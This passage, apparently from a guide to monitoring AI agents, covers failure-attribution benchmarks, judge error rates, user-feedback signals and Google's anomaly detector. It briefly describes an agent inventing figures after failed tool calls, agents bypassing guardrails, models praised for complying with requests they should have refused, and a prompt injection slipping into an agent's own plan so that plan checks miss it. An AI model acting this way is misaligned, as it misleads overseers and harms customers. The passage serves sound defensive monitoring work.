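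*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set a broader task, to find every error in a trace and say what kind it was. Its 148 traces use the OpenTelemetry format, so they look much like a company's own. Some come from agents answering research questions in the GAIA benchmark, and the rest from a coding agent fixing software bugs in SWE-bench. People marked 841 errors, which took almost two hours per trace, including four rounds of checking. Reviewers changed 5% to 6% of the spans they checked, but they started from someone else's labels, so this figure doesn't measure independent agreement.

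The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy of 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on the coding traces. Joint accuracy requires the model to get both the location and the kind of error right. These results are weak evidence of how often agents make each kind of error in ordinary use, because the team added restrictions to the coding agent's instructions to provoke mistakes.

### Why the decisive step is hard to find

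Mistakes are hard to find partly because traces are long. The coding traces in TRAIL average about 617,000 tokens, which exceeded the input limits of three of the eight models. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, step accuracy fell to almost zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps.

An early error can also affect later steps. If an agent misreads a price, its later calculations may be sound and still give the wrong total, so a judge can find a wrong result without finding a suspicious step near it. In one GAIA trace, an agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video. It called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments, kept trying after errors, found no relevant evidence and invented both numbers. The invention is easy to blame, but without it the agent would have admitted failure and still not answered the question.

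Finally, there may be several steps whose correction would have saved the task. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by imagining a different run. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a trajectory $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the trajectory after someone replaces the mistaken action at step $t$ with a correct one and adjusts the later steps accordingly. The decisive step is then

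$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau)=1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\}.$$

Taking the minimum picks out the earliest such step. This gives every trace a single answer, but choosing the earliest is a convention. Because the definition also allows later steps to change, a literal reading could pick out an early slip that did little harm. In practice, the annotators looked for the most serious mistakes, which is more sensible but also more subjective.

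In the refund example, the first payment request was correct. The decisive step is probably step 8, where the model decided to pay again without checking the status of the first attempt with the payment service. A reader could also choose step 9, where the second payment went out. The best repair is an idempotency key in the refund tool, which doesn't correspond to any mistaken step by the agent.

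Human labels have the same ambiguity. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes a TRAIL trace in which an agent repeated the same invalid tool call four times. The annotators attributed the error to the tool's span twice and to the model's span twice. A judge that consistently chose the model's span would be marked wrong on two of the four. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a better target, a ranking of plausible steps by how many annotators chose them.

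### How far newer models have moved

Newer models have not done better on TRAIL when they read a whole trace at once. Madvil and colleagues at the evaluation vendor Deepchecks repeated the test with models from 2026 and compared them with the company's own product, which uses GPT-5.4 to judge each span separately and adds a few checks on the whole trace.

| Judge | How it reads the trace | Joint accuracy, GAIA | Joint accuracy, SWE-bench |
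|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025 result) | All at once | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | All at once | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All at once | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All at once | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 in the Deepchecks product | Span by span | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The same model improves about fourfold on GAIA when it judges one span at a time, so the method seems to matter more than the choice of model. But this is a vendor's test of its own product. Joint accuracy, as Madvil and colleagues define it, also counts only how many of the reported errors match a human label, so a judge loses no points for errors it misses. The product's lead over GPT-5.4 on GAIA shrinks to 0.547 against 0.434 on a score that considers only the kinds of error and penalises omissions.

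Judging spans separately can also miss mistakes. In the airflow trace, the span checks found the invalid arguments, but only the checks on the whole trace caught the pointless repetition. Span checks would miss the double refund in the same way, so the shop would need both kinds of check.

The strongest recent models do better than earlier ones at naming the decisive step. *CatchBench* (2026) had judges read whole traces with each step cut to 1,500 characters, and GPT-5.5 named the right step first in 45% of failed runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% over repeated runs. In 2025, GPT-4o averaged about 9% when it read whole logs at once, but on different traces, so part of the gain may come from easier material. An engineer who trusts even the newest judges will start at the wrong step about half the time.

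Models may already hold more information about where a mistake occurred than prompting brings out. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small open model. The classifier found the faulty step in 47.6% of cases, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt on the same model, though it may partly have learnt where in a trace mistakes tend to occur. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models used as judges.

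For now, a judge's answers are more useful in aggregate than individually. In the 2025 study, all three methods matched the human labels on which agent in one system caused the most failures, even though they did poorly on individual cases. If the shop's judge attributes 40 of 100 failed sessions to the step after a timeout, timeouts are a good place for an engineer to start, even if many of the 40 verdicts are wrong.

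### Correcting the failure rate for the judge's errors

Agents fail intermittently, so a company needs a failure rate as well as verdicts on individual sessions. In *Claw-Eval*, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91.3% of general tasks at least once in three attempts but 75.2% all three times. The share of sessions that a judge flags is not the failure rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out failures the judge missed.

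Suppose that a share $p$ of sessions is truly bad. The judge has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, where specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate. The flagged share $f$ consists of the bad sessions it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

$$f = ps + (1-p)(1-c).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the true rate:

$$p = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of sessions, the true rate of bad sessions is $0.03/0.75$, or 4%. Out of 10,000 sessions, 400 are bad and the judge catches 320 of them. It also flags 480 of the 9,600 harmless sessions, so 60% of its 800 flags are false.

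The flagged share also understates improvement. If the shop repairs its agent and the true rate halves to 2%, the judge will still flag 6.5% of sessions, so a manager who watches only the flags would think the repair had achieved little.

The correction depends heavily on specificity. With the same 8% flagged, a specificity of 0.93 would give a true rate of 1.4%, and 0.97 would give 6.5%. A company therefore has to measure specificity on many of its own harmless sessions. If the formula gives a negative rate, the measured specificity is probably too low or the sample too small.

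### A routine for an ordinary company

The shop can run its code checks on all 10,000 monthly sessions because they cost almost nothing. The checks compare refunds with the ledger, detect errors and timeouts, and count tokens and identical repeated calls. A session that breaks a hard rule, such as the refund limit, goes straight to a person.

A model judge then reads 2,000 sessions drawn at random from all sessions, including those the code checks flagged, so that the resulting rate describes the shop's traffic. The judge should answer a separate question for each part of good behaviour that code can't settle. *MAESTRO* found that judges given the same final answer and the same correct answer still disagreed about the detailed cause of a failure, so the shop should treat the judge's explanation as a lead for an engineer.

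Suppose the judge flags 160 of the 2,000 sessions, or 8%. People read 100 of the flagged sessions and 300 of the others, mixed together and with the judge's verdicts hidden so they don't influence the readers. At ten minutes each, this takes about 67 hours. Locating every error, as the TRAIL annotators did, would take far longer, so the readers should only decide whether each session was good or bad.

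If 40 of the 100 flagged sessions and 3 of the 300 others turn out to be bad, the shop can estimate its true failure rate directly:

$$0.08 \times 0.40 + 0.92 \times 0.01 \approx 4.1\%.$$

The judge's estimated sensitivity is about 78%, but that figure is based on three missed sessions. It would be 91% with one miss and 68% with five. The failure rate varies less, between 3.5% and 4.7%. The shop can measure sensitivity more precisely by adding the altered old sessions described earlier.

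In later months, the shop can use the formula with these measured values and have people read fewer sessions. It should repeat the full calibration whenever it changes the judge's model or prompt, since one judge's error rates don't carry over to another. It should also recalibrate after a major change to the agent, because the judge may miss a larger share of the new agent's mistakes.

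## What usage logs show about users' experience

The shop can't learn what users thought of its service by checking the agent's behaviour. The customer it paid twice left five stars, but a customer may leave one star after the agent correctly refuses a refund because the return period has ended.

Some users leave an explicit rating, such as stars or a thumbs-down. Many more give implicit signals during the session by rephrasing a request, interrupting the agent, undoing its work, leaving, or asking for a person. Later outcomes appear in other systems, for example when a customer writes again about the same order or a developer reverts the agent's code. The shop can detect rephrasing only if it stores messages, and it can link repeat contacts to a session by order number.

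| Signal | Tempting conclusion | What may have happened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Star rating | This is how satisfied users are | Only a few unusual users rated |
| Praise in the chat | The answer was good | The agent did something it should have refused |
| Rephrased request | The agent misunderstood | The user changed or refined the request |
| Interruption | The agent is failing | The user is watching closely, or already has enough |
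| Approved action | The user checked it | The user clicked out of habit |
| Undone work | The work was bad | The user was trying out an option |
| Silent departure | The problem is solved | The user gave up |
| Request for a person | The agent failed | The case needed a person from the start |
| Repeat contact | The first answer failed | The customer has a new problem |
| Work kept | The work was good | Nobody examined it |
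| Work reverted | The work was bad | The company's plans changed |

### Who leaves a rating

Suppose that 20% of the shop's users are dissatisfied and 2% of them leave a rating, while only 0.5% of satisfied users do. Out of 10,000 users, the 2,000 dissatisfied ones leave 40 ratings and the 8,000 satisfied ones also leave 40. Half of all ratings are negative, although four users in five are satisfied. In general, if $d$ is the share of dissatisfied users, and $r_d$ and $r_s$ are the shares of dissatisfied and satisfied users who leave a rating, the negative share of ratings is

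$$q = \frac{d\,r_d}{d\,r_d + (1-d)\,r_s}.$$

Despite this bias, a manager can follow the trend in ratings as long as the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users don't change, but ordinary design changes alter those rates. If the shop starts to display a rating box after each completed refund, and satisfied users become twice as likely to respond, the negative share of ratings falls from 50% to 33% without any change in satisfaction.

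The 80 ratings alone are consistent with anywhere from 0.4% to 99.6% of users being dissatisfied, because the other 9,920 users gave no answer. The shop would learn more by asking 400 randomly chosen users directly than by collecting more voluntary ratings, which would mostly repeat the original bias. If 200 reply and 40 of those are dissatisfied, the share among the 400 lies between 10%, if all the others are content, and 60%, if none of them are. That range is still wide, but reminders can narrow it by bringing in more replies.

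### Anthropic's study of how people supervise agents

Implicit signals can be collected without asking users to fill in a form. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used them to study how people supervise agents, drawing on millions of interactions. Some of the data came from Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, where it could follow whole sessions. The rest came from agents that other companies had built on its models. Anthropic couldn't reliably link those agents' requests into sessions, so it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls. A company that runs its own harness and records a conversation id can follow whole sessions, as Anthropic did with Claude Code.

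Claude Code's default settings at the time made users approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

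The increase in interruptions is small in percentage points, and the news site The Decoder calls it slight, but it raises the average over a 20-turn session from one interruption to 1.8.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise agents. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, and it means that the same objection can be recorded as either a rejection or an interruption. A new user who dislikes a command can reject it at the prompt, but someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. A company should therefore count rejections and interruptions together when it compares new users with experienced ones.

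The study can't establish that experience caused the change. People who disliked Claude Code probably left long before their 750th session. The data on experience covers only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared on February 18, 2026. Anyone with 750 sessions had therefore averaged about five a day, and such people probably differ from typical new users in other ways besides experience. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that software is easier to check than most other work.

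### What an interruption means

Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Another 7% came from users who already had enough help, 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their requirements. At least 19% of interruptions were therefore not complaints. The largest category is ambiguous because it combines the agent's mistakes with facts the agent could not have known. Privacy constraints kept Anthropic from checking Claude's classifications by hand against the underlying conversations.

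A little arithmetic shows why a higher interruption rate can accompany a better agent. Leave aside the harmless interruptions, and let $b$ be the share of turns that go wrong and $w$ the chance that the user notices and steps in. The interruption rate is then

$$i = b\,w.$$

If 20% of a new user's turns go wrong and the user catches 25% of them, the rate is 5%. If 15% of an experienced user's turns go wrong and the user catches 60% of them, the rate is 9%. These inputs are invented to match the published rates, since Anthropic measured neither $b$ nor $w$. A falling rate could likewise mean that the agent has improved or that users have stopped watching it.

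A second measure can help separate these explanations. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall in interventions would be poor evidence of improvement on its own. The success rate strengthens it, although Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded.

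Approvals are even less informative than interruptions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. In a test with 1,053 paid professionals, one prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. Still, the lower refusal rate later in sessions suggests that testers were approving prompts out of habit.

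That automated check became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. A session without manual approvals used to suggest that the user had chosen to trust the agent, but now it may only mean that the user kept the default. Companies that track such a measure should mark on their charts when defaults changed.

### Feedback inside the conversation

Users also react to an answer in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user messages after the opening request in 109 conversations from two public collections. In WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback on the previous answer. In LMSYS, where people mainly tried out and compared models, 43 of 74 did. From the fifth message onwards, all but two of 111 messages contained feedback. The feedback was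 mostly negative, and praise was rare.

These shares are too high to apply to all conversations. The LMSYS sample came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in those conversations, and every conversation in both samples had at least a second message, so people who left after one answer are missing. The definition of negative feedback also includes rephrasing and requests for further information, which is broad enough to count a user who asks for a label on a chart's axis.

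Software has trouble finding even this broad kind of feedback. Two human annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback (kappa 0.70). GPT-4o-mini, reading whole conversations, found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Newer models probably do better, but a company still has to measure its feedback detector's error rates, as it does for a model judge.

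Praise does not always mean that a model behaved well. Liu and colleagues found that requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When they read examples, they saw users thanking models for complying with requests that the models should have refused. The double refund is another such case.

The team also tested whether feedback could improve models, with mixed results. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that feedback is too noisy to be useful. They had models revise answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, a large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, while a small model did so in 53% with it and 26% without it. When only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, a judge model chose that revision 34%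 of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. Earlier studies that relied on model judges may therefore have undervalued feedback.

The exact figures for real conversations are unreliable because another model classified each problem as fixed or not, and its agreement with a human check was only 0.24 (kappa). On answers that the team had deliberately corrupted, agreement was 0.81 and feedback still helped, so the finding that feedback helps is more convincing than the estimate of how much.

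Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. The rest reflected personal wishes, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. A company that counted these messages as faults would blame the agent for not knowing what the user had not yet said. The mistake would last longer if the company also trained on user signals, as the coding-tool maker Cursor does.

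*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents, defines pushback more narrowly, and a company could adapt its definition. A message counts as pushback if the person corrects the agent, interrupts it, or changes direction because of what it did. It does not count if the person answers the agent's question, gives the next step after finished work, or adds information the agent could not have had. The model that applies the rule has to consider what the agent had just done as well as the tone of the message.

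Correcting an agent seems to be a normal part of working with it, even in sessions that go well. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected in a message in another 45.7%, so a company that counted only interruptions would miss about nine in ten cases of pushback. Yet a model judge gave 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, and human ratings of a sample were similar.

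### Customers who leave without a word

The rate of transfers to human staff can fall because more customers give up, although customer service managers often treat a low rate as a sign that the agent solves problems. Suppose that the shop's agent fails to solve 1,000 of 10,000 cases. At first, 600 of those customers ask for a person and 400 give up, so the transfer rate is 6%. The shop then makes the button for reaching a person harder to find, and now 200 customers ask and 800 give up. The transfer rate has fallen to 2%, but the agent still solves 9,000 cases and twice as many customers give up.

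In the trace, those 800 look much like customers who got their answer and closed the window. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with human staff. When customers stop replying, the company is unsure whether they got help or gave up.

A longer transcript may still not show what the user went on to do. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which people asked a chatbot for buying advice. In 49 of them, the user wrote nothing relevant afterwards. None of the other 18 users mentioned completing the purchase or giving up on it, so the absence of recorded purchases doesn't show how many people bought something.

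Missing sessions can also distort an average. Baumann and colleagues recorded sessions with a mean success score of 73.2. They calculate that if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without a record, and each deserved a score of zero, the true mean would be 65.9, and that it would be 51.2 if the share were 30%.

The shop can check whether customers contact it again. If half of the customers who give up on the agent contact the shop about the same order within a week, repeat contacts rise from 200 to 400 after the shop hides the button. The shop has to count contacts on every channel, since a customer who has given up on the agent will probably try the phone. This check still misses customers who never contact the shop again, so the random survey should include people whose sessions simply stopped.

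### What happens to the work afterwards

A company can check whether users keep the code that coding agents write. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, 59.4% of the code agents wrote ended up in the users' saved changes. The share was 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code the user kept. The agents may have done better work in those sessions, or the users may have checked it less closely, and a company would need to respond in opposite ways depending on which explanation is right.

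He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied this problem across a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

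The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months, and their main estimate is that adoption raised output by a factor of 1.46. Developers don't seem to have inflated the count by splitting up their work, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

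The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment held steady at about half of all pull requests, so reviewers gave roughly twice as many each, on average. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

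The usual quality measures barely moved. The merge rate fell slightly, and so did the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work. But a merge is weaker evidence of quality when fewer people examine the code, and the share of reverts can fall even when developers are undoing more work. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, so the reverted share fell by about a fifth. Neither measure includes defects that nobody has noticed yet. The evidence is against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim.

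This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so others may see smaller gains. The shift in review may also be uneven. Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the human review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests than for others. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. A company that investigates this in its own records is monitoring its employees as well as its agents, and employment law may limit that monitoring.

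### Measures that work in pairs

He and colleagues advise companies to pair any target with other signals. Four such pairs would cover most of the misreadings described here for the shop's refund agent and its coding agents.

| Measure | How it misleads | Measure to read beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction in a random survey | Overpaid customers are delighted | Policy violations in the same sessions |
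| Transfers to human staff | The rate falls when the shop hides the button | Repeat contacts about the same order within a week, in any channel |
| Interruptions and rejected actions per 100 turns | The rate falls when users stop watching | Faults that reviewers find in a random sample of uninterrupted turns |
| Share of the agent's code that developers keep | The share rises when nobody checks the code | Share of changes with a written human review |

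The shop should set targets for both measures in a pair or for neither. If managers reward only a low transfer rate, staff have a reason to hide the button again, and the cost of repeat contacts will come out of someone else's budget. The written reviews can also become a formality once people know the company counts them, so an experienced engineer should read a few each month to check whether the reviewers understood the code.

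## Google's detector for abnormal agent behaviour

The shop needs a baseline for its agent's behaviour to find out whether the double refund was a fault, a fraud or the result of a prompt injection. In April 2026 Google announced Agent Anomaly Detection, a service that searches the traces of companies' agents for unusual behaviour. Other companies can copy its basic design, but they should understand what alerts from such a detector mean before they pay people to read them.

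### Anomalies, policy breaches and attacks

An anomaly is behaviour that departs from the baseline, a policy breach is an action the company's rules forbid, and an attack is a deliberate attempt to steal or cause harm. The three often coincide, for example when a prompt injection makes an agent send customer records to a stranger, but each can occur without the other two.

| Case at the refund shop | Anomaly | Policy breach | Attack |
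|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp recall brings 300 valid refund requests in one hour | Yes | No | No |
| The agent routinely grants refunds a day after the return period ends | No | Yes | No |
| A customer claims a refund with a photo of someone else's broken lamp | No | No | Yes |

A baseline would flag only the recall, which is harmless. A rule that compares dates would catch the late refunds. Neither would catch the fraudulent photo, because the agent follows its policy and takes its usual steps. To catch it, the shop would have to compare the photo with those in earlier claims.

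Google has separate products for rule breaches and attacks. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a policy engine that checks every proposed tool call before it runs and denies those that violate the company's written rules or depart from the user's request. For attacks, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists detectors for malicious programs, searches for passwords, and reverse shells, which are connections that let an outsider run commands on the agent's machine.

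Agent Anomaly Detection and the attack detectors overlap. One attack detector treats an anomaly as evidence of an attack, since it fires when a program that doesn't normally open a command shell opens one. Agent Anomaly Detection also looks for agents that bypass their guardrails, which is a breach.

Researchers also use the word "anomaly" in different ways. Wang and colleagues apply it to any event that disrupts a task or prevents an agent from completing it. They also count violations of security policy, whether or not an attacker caused them. The recall isn't an anomaly by their definition, because every customer gets the right refund. A company comparing two products' alert counts should check how each vendor defines the word.

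### How the detector works

Google's detector analyses OpenTelemetry logs and traces in three layers, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*. In the first, statistical models and small machine-learning models look for outliers and filter out some of the ordinary traffic. The second is a more resource-intensive analysis that produces a verdict on each flagged session, with a written explanation. The third examines individual tool calls, including the history of their parameters.

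The statistical filter saves money by reducing the number of sessions the model judge has to read. The judge uses about 2,600 tokens to read a session like the double refund, so a million such sessions would take 2.6 billion. If the filter passes on only 1% of them, the judge uses 26 million. But the judge doesn't read the sessions the filter discards, so if the filter catches 60% of harmful sessions, the detector can't catch more than 60%, however good the judge is. A company that builds its own version should therefore also send the judge a random sample of unflagged sessions, as OpenAI does with traffic that its probes let through.

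Google's default detectors cover five kinds of threat. Four come from a list of agent risks by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security:

- Tool misuse includes dangerous combinations of tools, manipulated parameters and prompt injections in material the agent reads.
- Privilege abuse means that an agent acts with authority it shouldn't have, for example because someone with fewer permissions tricked it into using its own.
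- Cascading failures are faults that spread through a workflow, such as endless loops and repeated retries.
- Rogue agents abandon their assigned role or bypass their guardrails.

Google adds resource exhaustion, which covers runaway use of computing power, tokens or network bandwidth. The double refund could count as tool misuse, or as a cascading failure because it began with a retry, but a single retry is weak evidence of either.

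Each finding lists the detectors that fired, the agent runs concerned and a confidence score between 0 and 1, according to Google Cloud's programming reference. The score is meant to show how likely the session is to contain a true anomaly. A customer can test this by reading 50 findings with scores near 0.9. If the scores are accurate, about 45 should be true anomalies. Even a score of 1 wouldn't mean that the session was harmful, since a true anomaly can be harmless.

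The refund shop could use the service only if its agent ran on Google's Agent Runtime and used version 1.2 or later of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python. The shop would also have to keep its logs and traces in Google's US storage and record the text of prompts and responses. OpenTelemetry's guidance leaves that recording off by default.

Google automatically adds agents that meet these conditions to a list of "monitored agents", but it doesn't analyse their records until the customer switches the analysis on. A manager who sees an agent on the list could easily assume that the analysis is already running. The list also leaves out agents that don't meet the conditions, so a company can't use it as an inventory of its agents.

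Because the analysis runs separately from the agent, the detector doesn't slow the agent down, but it also can't prevent the action it reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* says that the detector works "in real time", while Google's documentation says "near real-time" and gives no figure in minutes. Both refunds went out within 40 seconds, so even a one-minute delay would be too long. The policy engine acts early enough, but a rule that checks each call separately would miss the repetition.

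Google publishes no sensitivity or false-positive rate for the detector, and there don't seem to be any independent figures. The detector may not have many users yet. Customers have to request access through a form, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* contain no entry for it between April 22 and November 23, 2026. By contrast, the policy engine entered public preview on June 29. Customers who get access to the detector would have to measure its error rates themselves, for example by testing it on old sessions altered to contain a known fault.

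### Scoring the refund against a baseline

Google doesn't explain its statistical models, but a very simple baseline shows the principle. The shop counts how often each tool follows each other tool in its past sessions, and turns the counts into probabilities. It then scores a new session by how improbable its steps are on average. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tools the agent used, in order, and $x_0$ marks the start of the session, the score is

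$$A = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(x_i \mid x_{i-1}).$$

Rarer steps add more to the score, and a step that always happens has a probability of 1 and adds nothing. Dividing by $n$ keeps long sessions from scoring high just because they are long. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Probability | $-\ln P$ | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, then `lookup_order` | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
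| `lookup_order`, then `retrieval` | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| `retrieval`, then `issue_refund` | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| `issue_refund`, then `issue_refund` | 0.002 | 6.21 | 1.88 |

A normal refund scores 0.44, and the second payment raises the score to 1.88. To choose an alert threshold, the shop can score last month's 10,000 sessions and pick the value that 1% of them exceed. The shop will then get about 100 alerts a month even when nothing is wrong.

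The average works less well for long sessions. If the agent made 39 normal calls and issued a second refund, the score would be only 0.58. The shop should therefore also look at the least probable step.

The baseline can also help explain the double refund. Suppose the probability of 0.002 means that the agent issued a second refund after 20 of 10,000 refund calls, and that all 20 were among the 800 calls that timed out. The agent would then have issued a second refund after 2.5% of timeouts and never after a refund that succeeded, which would suggest that it handles timeouts badly. Customers who exploit the busy hours would produce the same pattern, so the shop should check whether a few people account for most of the 20 sessions. This check requires a user ID in the records, and Google added one to its logs of prompts and responses in May 2026.

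### What a baseline misses

This score uses only tool names, so a $1,500 refund for a $150 lamp would score 0.44, as would the refund for the fraudulent photo. Two legitimate refunds for two broken lamps would score 1.88 and trigger an alert. A better baseline would also include the amount, the payee and the order. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar detector for human insiders, which learns how users, resources and actions relate to one another. More detail helps only against attacks that leave an unusual trace in the chosen data, and an attacker who knows what is normal can keep to normal amounts.

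A new agent has no history to compare with. If second refunds follow one refund in 500, there is an 82% chance that the shop will see none in its first 100 refunds. The estimated probability would then be zero and the score infinite. Engineers usually avoid this by adding a small number to every count, but the score then depends on the number they choose. They can't tell from 100 refunds whether a second refund is a rare routine event or something that should never happen.

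*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on each agent as a baseline. The data should include how often the agent uses each tool, how many rounds of reasoning it needs, how often it passes cases to people and how many tasks it completes. At the shop's volume, that would be roughly 5,000 to 9,000 sessions. If someone is already abusing the agent in those weeks, the abuse becomes part of the baseline.

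Normal behaviour also changes, so AWS advises companies to keep updating the baseline, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones. It warns that a baseline frozen at launch will eventually flag every day as abnormal. But if the baseline keeps moving, abuse that grows slowly can come to count as normal. Suppose that second refunds start at 0.2% of all refunds, that this share grows by 25% a week, and that the shop raises an alert when it exceeds 1.5 times the previous week's. After ten weeks the share has risen more than ninefold, to about 1.9%, without an alert, and the double refund's score has fallen from 1.88 to 1.32.

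Comparison with the original baseline would have triggered an alert in the second week. The shop can therefore keep a fixed baseline alongside the moving one and have a person decide when to replace the fixed one. That person should compare the change with the dates of new agent versions and policies, as AWS also recommends.

### Drift and the right people to alert

AWS distinguishes three kinds of gradual change, or drift. In data drift, the requests change, as when more customers return gifts in January. In concept drift, the right response to the same request changes, for example because the shop extends its return period. In performance drift, the agent's work gets worse. A company that confuses them will apply the wrong remedy, such as rewriting a refund agent's instructions when only the requests have changed.

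AWS also recommends routing alerts by type so that urgent ones don't get lost among trivial ones. Performance anomalies, such as slow responses, trigger an automated investigation. Changes in behaviour go to a human reviewer, and anything relevant to security goes to the security team immediately.

This is sensible, but it assumes the company already knows what kind of problem it has. The double refund begins as a slow response, continues as unusual behaviour and may turn out to be fraud. If the shop's software routes the alert by the timeout, no person will look at it. The shop could instead route alerts by possible loss. Any alert about an extra payment would then go to a person, and alerts about several extra payments to the same customer would go to the security team.

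### Comparing the plan with the actions

A company can also compare what an agent did with what it planned to do. This needs no history, so it works from an agent's first session. *BekchiAI* (Toruk, 2026) describes a monitoring platform that records the tools and web addresses an agent plans to use. The platform compares the planned tools with the actual calls and produces three lists: tools that were planned and used, used but not planned, and planned but not used. It then gives a verdict on the session.

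Comparing the sets of planned and used tools would probably miss the double refund, because it ignores how often the agent used each tool. The agent planned to look up the order, read the policy and issue a refund, and it used exactly those three tools. The shop would also have to compare the number of calls, which would show one planned refund and two actual ones.

Counting calls will produce false alarms, because agents have good reasons to depart from a plan, such as a failed order lookup. The check is also only as reliable as the plan, which the agent writes itself. If the customer's first message already contains a prompt injection, the agent may include the harmful action in its plan, and the comparison will show no discrepancy. Toruk doesn't report how often the check catches real problems.

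The platform applies a similar check to web addresses. It trusts the addresses in the plan and on a list of approved sites, and flags any other address that differs from a trusted one by at most two characters. This would catch an imitation that replaces the letter l with the digit 1. An operator can also stop a running agent remotely, but this relies on the agent regularly checking the platform for commands, so it won't work if the agent has lost its connection.

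### A detection experiment with known anomalies

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) measured how well a small neural network can detect abnormal trajectories, or sequences of agent steps. The network learnt from 5,752 good trajectories to match each one to its task, and to compress and reconstruct it. A trajectory counts as an anomaly if it fits its task poorly or if the network can't reconstruct it well. Using both matching and reconstruction gave an F1 score of 0.92 on validation data, compared with 0.82 for matching alone and 0.75 for reconstruction alone.

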